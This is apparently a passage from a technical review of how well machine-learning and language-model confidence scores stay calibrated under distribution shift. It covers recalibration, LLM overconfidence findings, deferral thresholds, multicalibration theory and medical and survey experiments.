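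In the experiments, the gap in accuracy poorly predicted whether Platt scaling would help or harm. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and only 0.09 for the second set of answers. Sampling noise must be part of the reason, since a gap estimated from 16 answers in each domain has a standard error of up to 0.18. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 target answers was more useful, since in both sets of answers it predicted how much error would remain after correction.

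Afrin and Shihab also turned the inequality into a formal test that rejects a map only if it must be miscalibrated in the target. The test rejected no maps with 16 labels and detected only 13% of the bad ones with 1,024 labels per domain. A few labels are better used to fit a temperature, particularly as no method can guarantee calibration without labels or assumptions about the shift.

### Newer models on easy and hard tasks

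More recent tests show that calibration still depends heavily on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easy science questions. People show the same pattern, which arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. This suggests that stated confidence will tend to be too high for whichever groups of questions are hardest for a model.

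In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested flagship models on a simple chart-reading quiz in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98% but was right only 84% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89% and being right 97% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was much more overconfident on a harder task, according to *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which reported results in November for 87 open problems in geometry. The Ultra version put its average chance of solving them at 62% but solved nine, or 10%.

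Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the model was overconfident by 51 points. Part of that gap comes from the design. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance, so problems whose chances it had overestimated were more likely to make the list. This selection effect alone could hardly explain the whole gap.

A model trained for calibration can be well calibrated overall but still vary between tasks. *GLiDE* (2026), a model trained to give calibrated decisions, has an ECE of 2.0% overall, but 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge tasks. The best model can also change with the task. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on artificial cases whose true probabilities could be calculated exactly. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities when predicting which papers reviewers would accept, while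 Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best when predicting which companies would default.

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve models' confidence estimates. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 had a better Brier score with standard or high reasoning effort than with low effort. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) found that extra reasoning made GPT-5.2's calibration worse on questions about future events. The five models in that test were wrong 27% of the time when their confidence exceeded 90%.

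### Deferring to a person when confidence is low

Many systems accept a model's answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise ask a person to check it. If the model is underconfident for one group, as Llama 3 is for languages other than English, staff would spend time checking many correct answers. With an overconfident model like Aya, the system would accept too many wrong answers without review.

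In the patient study, OpenBioLLM's confidence fell by 5.5 points when the patient was gay, so a fixed confidence threshold would probably send more of those cases to a doctor, which would give some protection against its extra mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate rose by 3 points, but its confidence barely changed, so its extra mistakes would mostly go unchecked.

If staff can check only a fixed number of answers, ranking the answers correctly by confidence matters more than having accurate probabilities. Khaitan and colleagues' model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, but only 5 of the other 70, so its confidence was useful for choosing where to focus effort. But a ranking across several languages works only if answers with the same confidence are equally likely to be correct in each language. Otherwise staff will check answers in the languages with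 the lowest confidence, which may not be the languages with the most mistakes.

Recalibration can lead to worse decisions if the threshold for accepting answers stays fixed. When Afrin and Shihab accepted only answers with a score of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and increased the overall loss from the decisions. Anyone who recalibrates a model should therefore choose the threshold again.

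Relying on the model to decline questions it can't answer is not yet a good substitute. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, measures how often models guess instead of declining when they don't have the right answer. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 92%, but still guessed in 51% of these cases in September.

The most direct check is to take answers the system would accept without review and count the mistakes separately for each language, patient group and task. This requires more labels than fitting a temperature. If 16 accepted answers in Swahili are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 17%. It would take about 60 correct answers in a row to be reasonably sure the rate is below 5%.

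## Whether calibration within groups survives a shift

Calibrating a model's scores within groups can also help keep the scores calibrated when the population changes. How much it helps depends on whether the change affects the sizes of the groups, the mix of people within them, or the chance of the outcome for a given kind of person.

### When only the groups' shares change

Suppose everyone belongs to exactly one group, and the score is calibrated in each group. In the target, the groups have different shares, but people in a given group with a given score still have the outcome at the same rate. Splitting the people with score p by group gives

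P_t(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = Σ over groups a of P_t(A = a | f(X) = p) × P_t(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, A = a).

Group calibration makes the last factor equal to p in every group, and the shares add up to 1, so the sum is p. The score therefore stays calibrated whatever the new shares are. If each group's rate is only within 0.02 of the score, the overall rate is too, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers it averages.

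The loan applicants' separate scores of 0.32 and 0.22 would thus be right at any branch, while the pooled score of 0.31 was right only for a 90:10 mix. Conversely, a score that stays calibrated under every change in shares must be calibrated in each group, since the target population could consist entirely of that group.

The condition that each group stays the same inside is hard to meet. Suppose half of a hospital's over-80s with a score of 0.30 live at home and have a 20% chance of readmission, and the other half live in nursing homes and have a 40% chance, so the score is right on average. At a hospital where three-quarters of the over-80s with that score live in nursing homes, 35% are readmitted. The score is then 5 percentage points too low, even though the chance of readmission in each setting is the same. Splitting the over-80s by where they live would solve this, but patients at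 the next hospital may differ in some other way.

### One correction for many targets

In *Universal adaptability* (2022), Kim, Kern and colleagues show how to prepare for many such differences at once. They want to estimate the average outcome in a target population where nobody has recorded outcomes. The usual method estimates each person's propensity score, the chance that someone with their features comes from the source rather than the target, and converts it into an importance weight. The analyst must repeat this for every new target. Kim and colleagues instead correct the model once, using only source data, and then average its predictions over the people in each target.

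This works because, under covariate shift, the average error in the target is a weighted average of the errors in the source:

E_t[Y − f(X)] = E_s[w(X) × (Y − f(X))],

where w(X) is the importance weight. Multiaccuracy makes an expression like the one on the right close to zero when w is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Kim and colleagues extend it from groups to a whole class of weights. If the class includes the weights for a particular target, the average score there is within the tolerance α of the average outcome, even if nobody had that target in mind.

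If the class includes only an approximation w′ to the true weights, the error is at most

α + E_s[ |w(X) − w′(X)| ],

because an outcome and a score never differ by more than 1. Kim and colleagues call a model universally adaptable if, for every target, its estimate is nearly as accurate as the one from the best propensity score in a chosen class. They prove that a model corrected for the matching weights has this property, with an extra error of at most the sum above.

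They call the condition multicalibration, but it is the weaker property of multiaccuracy, which keeps only the average prediction accurate in the target. To keep each score calibrated there, the weighted errors must also average close to zero among people with that score. Calibration within a target group also requires the class to include the weights multiplied by membership in that group. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) prove that a model multicalibrated on all these products in the source remains multicalibrated for the groups in the target, apart from an error that grows with the distance between the true weights and the nearest ones in the class.

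### A test with two health surveys

Kim and colleagues tried this on two US surveys linked to death records. The source was a health examination survey of 20,050 adults, and the target was an interview survey of 19,738. Over-75s made up 14% of the source and 7% of the target. In the source, 27.7% died within 15 years, compared with 17.6% in the target. The researchers trained a random forest on the source, then corrected it by repeatedly fitting a linear regression to its errors. The table shows how many percentage points too high (+) or too low (−) each estimate of the target's death rate was.

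| Group | True rate | Source average | Weighting fitted to the group | Random forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | +10.1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Men | 18.8% | +11.8 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Women | 16.5% | +8.6 | +4.0 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2% | +1.6 | −0.4 | +6.0 | +1.8 |
| Aged 65 to 69 | 45.5% | +3.1 | −5.2 | −3.5 | −2.0 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3% | +4.2 | +2.9 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
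| White | 18.7% | +18.6 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Black | 18.9% | +4.1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | +8.2 | +0.5 | +2.9 | +1.6 |

The correction reduced the forest's error in 11 of the 12 groups tested, all except the over-75s. The corrected forest also beat weighting in seven of the 12, which is impressive because the weighting used data from the target and the correction did not. But an error of 1.8 points is large for people aged 18 to 24, whose estimated death rate of 4.0% was nearly double the true rate. The comparison covers only each group's average, so it does not show whether individual scores stayed calibrated.

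### Choosing the class of weights

A second experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that a correction can work poorly when the class does not fit the shift. They took online interviews with 31,319 people, estimated how these people differed from the respondents to higher-quality surveys, and exaggerated the difference to create increasingly extreme targets. They then estimated how many people had voted in the 2014 midterm election. The uncorrected forest's error grew steadily with the shift, while a correction based on linear regression kept the error low. A correction based on decision trees worked when a tree had generated the shift, but left considerable errors when the shift came from a logistic regression.

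Ye and Li found the reverse in simulations with curved, irregular subgroups and shifts, where tree-based corrections helped much more than linear ones. Ye and Li suggest trees as the safer default when little is known about the target, but the voting experiment gives reason to doubt that any default is safe. A developer who expects the next hospital's patients to be older, or to come from another region, should make sure the correction can use age and region.

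Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion about using a classifier's output to estimate how common something is. Standard methods adjust for the classifier's known error rates, which they assume are the same in every population. In a simulated covariate shift, these methods became more biased as the shift grew, while a multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth. Multicalibration also substantially reduced the bias in estimates of employment across US states and in a language model's classification of political texts from four countries. Linder and colleagues advise calibrating on data that covers the main features on which target populations may differ.

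### Groups that are missing, hidden or very small

No correction can ensure that a model is calibrated for people who are absent from the source. If the calibration set comes from a hospital that treats only adults, the model can give children any scores and still satisfy multicalibration, because the data include no children to check those scores against. It is harmless for a target to leave out people who are in the source, as the targets in every row of the survey table except the first do.

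A group can also be present but not recorded in the data. Ye and Li simulated outcomes that depended on two group characteristics, then removed both from the data used to fit and correct the model. None of the corrections, including those based on flexible trees, noticeably reduced the groups' errors. As with the lender whose files did not identify A and B, a change in these groups' shares would be concept shift.

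Small groups are a problem because the tolerance α in the formulas above limits a group's average error multiplied by its share of the source. For a target consisting only of that group, Ye and Li's bound becomes

α ÷ the group's share of the source.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is 0.05 for a group that makes up 20% of the source, but a nearly meaningless 0.5 for one that makes up 2%. Futami and Ishida warn that small cells can pass such a test even when their own calibration error is large, so they also report the worst group's ECE. Measuring the error inside each group avoids dividing by the group's share, but the algorithm still skips the smallest cells.

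A shift can increase the overall error caused by such an oversight. In the earlier example, scores were 0.3 too low for 2% of the population, and the overall average was off by only 0.006. If that group grows to 20% of the target population, the average is off by 0.06.

### When the chances change inside a group

None of these guarantees covers concept shift. If a recession raises the default rate in loan group B from 22% to 30%, the score of 0.22 becomes 8 percentage points too low, however carefully the lender calibrated it on earlier borrowers.

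Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, consider a milder change, a label shift within one group. For example, new diagnostic criteria that fit women better might raise the number of women diagnosed. Suppose women's base rate rises from 20% to 33%. Their base-rate odds double, so a woman with a score of 0.30 now has a 46% chance of a diagnosis, while a man with the same score still has a 30% chance. When Parikh and colleagues widened the gap between two groups' base rates in this way, the difference between the groups' average calibration errors grew, whichever training method they used. Group calibration in the source still helps here, because anyone who knows women's new base rate can apply the label shift correction to women's scores alone.

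Removing information about group membership from a model can widen the difference in calibration between groups. Parikh and colleagues trained models to represent two groups identically, which forces the groups to have the same distribution of scores even if their base rates differ. On a version of the Adult data altered to widen the gap in base rates, this raised the difference between the groups' average calibration errors from 2 points to 23.

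Testing for concept shift with the wrong groups can give false reassurance. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) compares a language model's simulated ratings of the two main US parties with survey respondents' ratings. With people grouped by age, the calibration slopes were 0.61 to 0.98 (1 is ideal), and the simulated data passed the study's test. With people grouped by party, some slopes were far from 1 and some had the wrong sign. An auditor should therefore choose groups in which the relation between features and outcome is most likely to differ.

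The same limitation applies to a theorem in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026), which bounds the share of wrong predictions that a multiaccurate classifier makes in the target. The bound has two main parts. One measures how much the mix of features has changed, and can be estimated from unlabelled data. The other is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the chosen class could achieve on both populations. Earlier bounds also included the lowest error achievable in the source, which multiaccuracy makes unnecessary. But concept shift affects the lowest combined error, which generally cannot be estimated without labels from the target.

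### Calibrating on several hospitals at once

Data from several populations can reveal which relations are unstable. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) require a score to be calibrated in each training domain, such as each hospital. The score is then calibrated in any mixture of those hospitals, by the argument about group shares. Wald and colleagues ask when it will be calibrated in a new hospital.

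Suppose patients with a score of 0.9 are ill 85% of the time at one hospital and 95% of the time at another. The model may be relying on something that means different things in the two places, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. Wald and colleagues prove that calibration across enough hospitals rules out such reliance in a simple setting, where the features follow bell curves, the model is linear, the base rate is the same everywhere, and the hospitals are sufficiently varied. If d features have an unstable relation to the outcome, a model calibrated in more than 2d hospitals must ignore all of them, and so stays calibrated in every other hospital of this kind. With ten unstable features, the model must be calibrated in at least 21 hospitals for this guarantee to apply.

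The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues regard it as motivation rather than a full justification for using the method on real networks. They tested two remedies. One is a version of isotonic regression that minimizes the squared error in the worst training domain instead of the error pooled across training domains. The other retrains the network's top layers with a penalty for calibration error in each domain. The table shows accuracy in new domains for networks with standard training.

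| Method | Satellite images, worst new region | Tissue images, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 32.6% | 66.7% |
| Isotonic regression, pooled | 33.1% | 71.2% |
| Isotonic regression, worst domain | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Penalty in each domain | 44.2% | 75.8% |

The improvement on satellite images is much larger than the variation between training runs. On tissue images, the uncorrected network's accuracy varied so much (a standard deviation of 14 points over four runs) that the improvement could be due to chance. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that calibration carries over.

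Calibration in each hospital is a form of multicalibration in which the weights depend on the outcome as well as the features. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) uses such weights to extend multicalibration to concept shift. The class of weights has to be limited to plausible changes, because no useful model could be calibrated for every group defined by its outcomes. Data from several hospitals help show which changes occur.

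### Medical models after a change of place, time or population

Kapash and colleagues tested whether a correction for subgroups survives more realistic shifts. They trained medical prediction models on real patient data and corrected them for multiaccuracy in subgroups defined by combinations of features such as age, gender and socioeconomic status. They then tested the models on data that differed from the training data in place and time, and on data that simulated the effects of migration.

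The correction reduced the subgroups' mean error in the target by 71.8% and the variance of the error across subgroups by 70.7%, averaged over the two experiments. Both measures are based on calibration-in-the-large. The fall in variance is stronger evidence that correcting subgroups separately was worthwhile, because raising or lowering everyone's score by the same amount would leave the variance unchanged.

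The remaining errors could still matter. If the mean error was 5 percentage points before the correction, it would still be about 1.4 points afterward. A 70.7% fall in variance is a fall of only about 46% in the standard deviation, so the spread of errors between subgroups was still more than half its original size. Without a shift, a similar correction by Barda and colleagues cut the standard deviation by at least 76%. The shift may therefore have reduced the benefit, although differences between the models and patients could also explain the gap.
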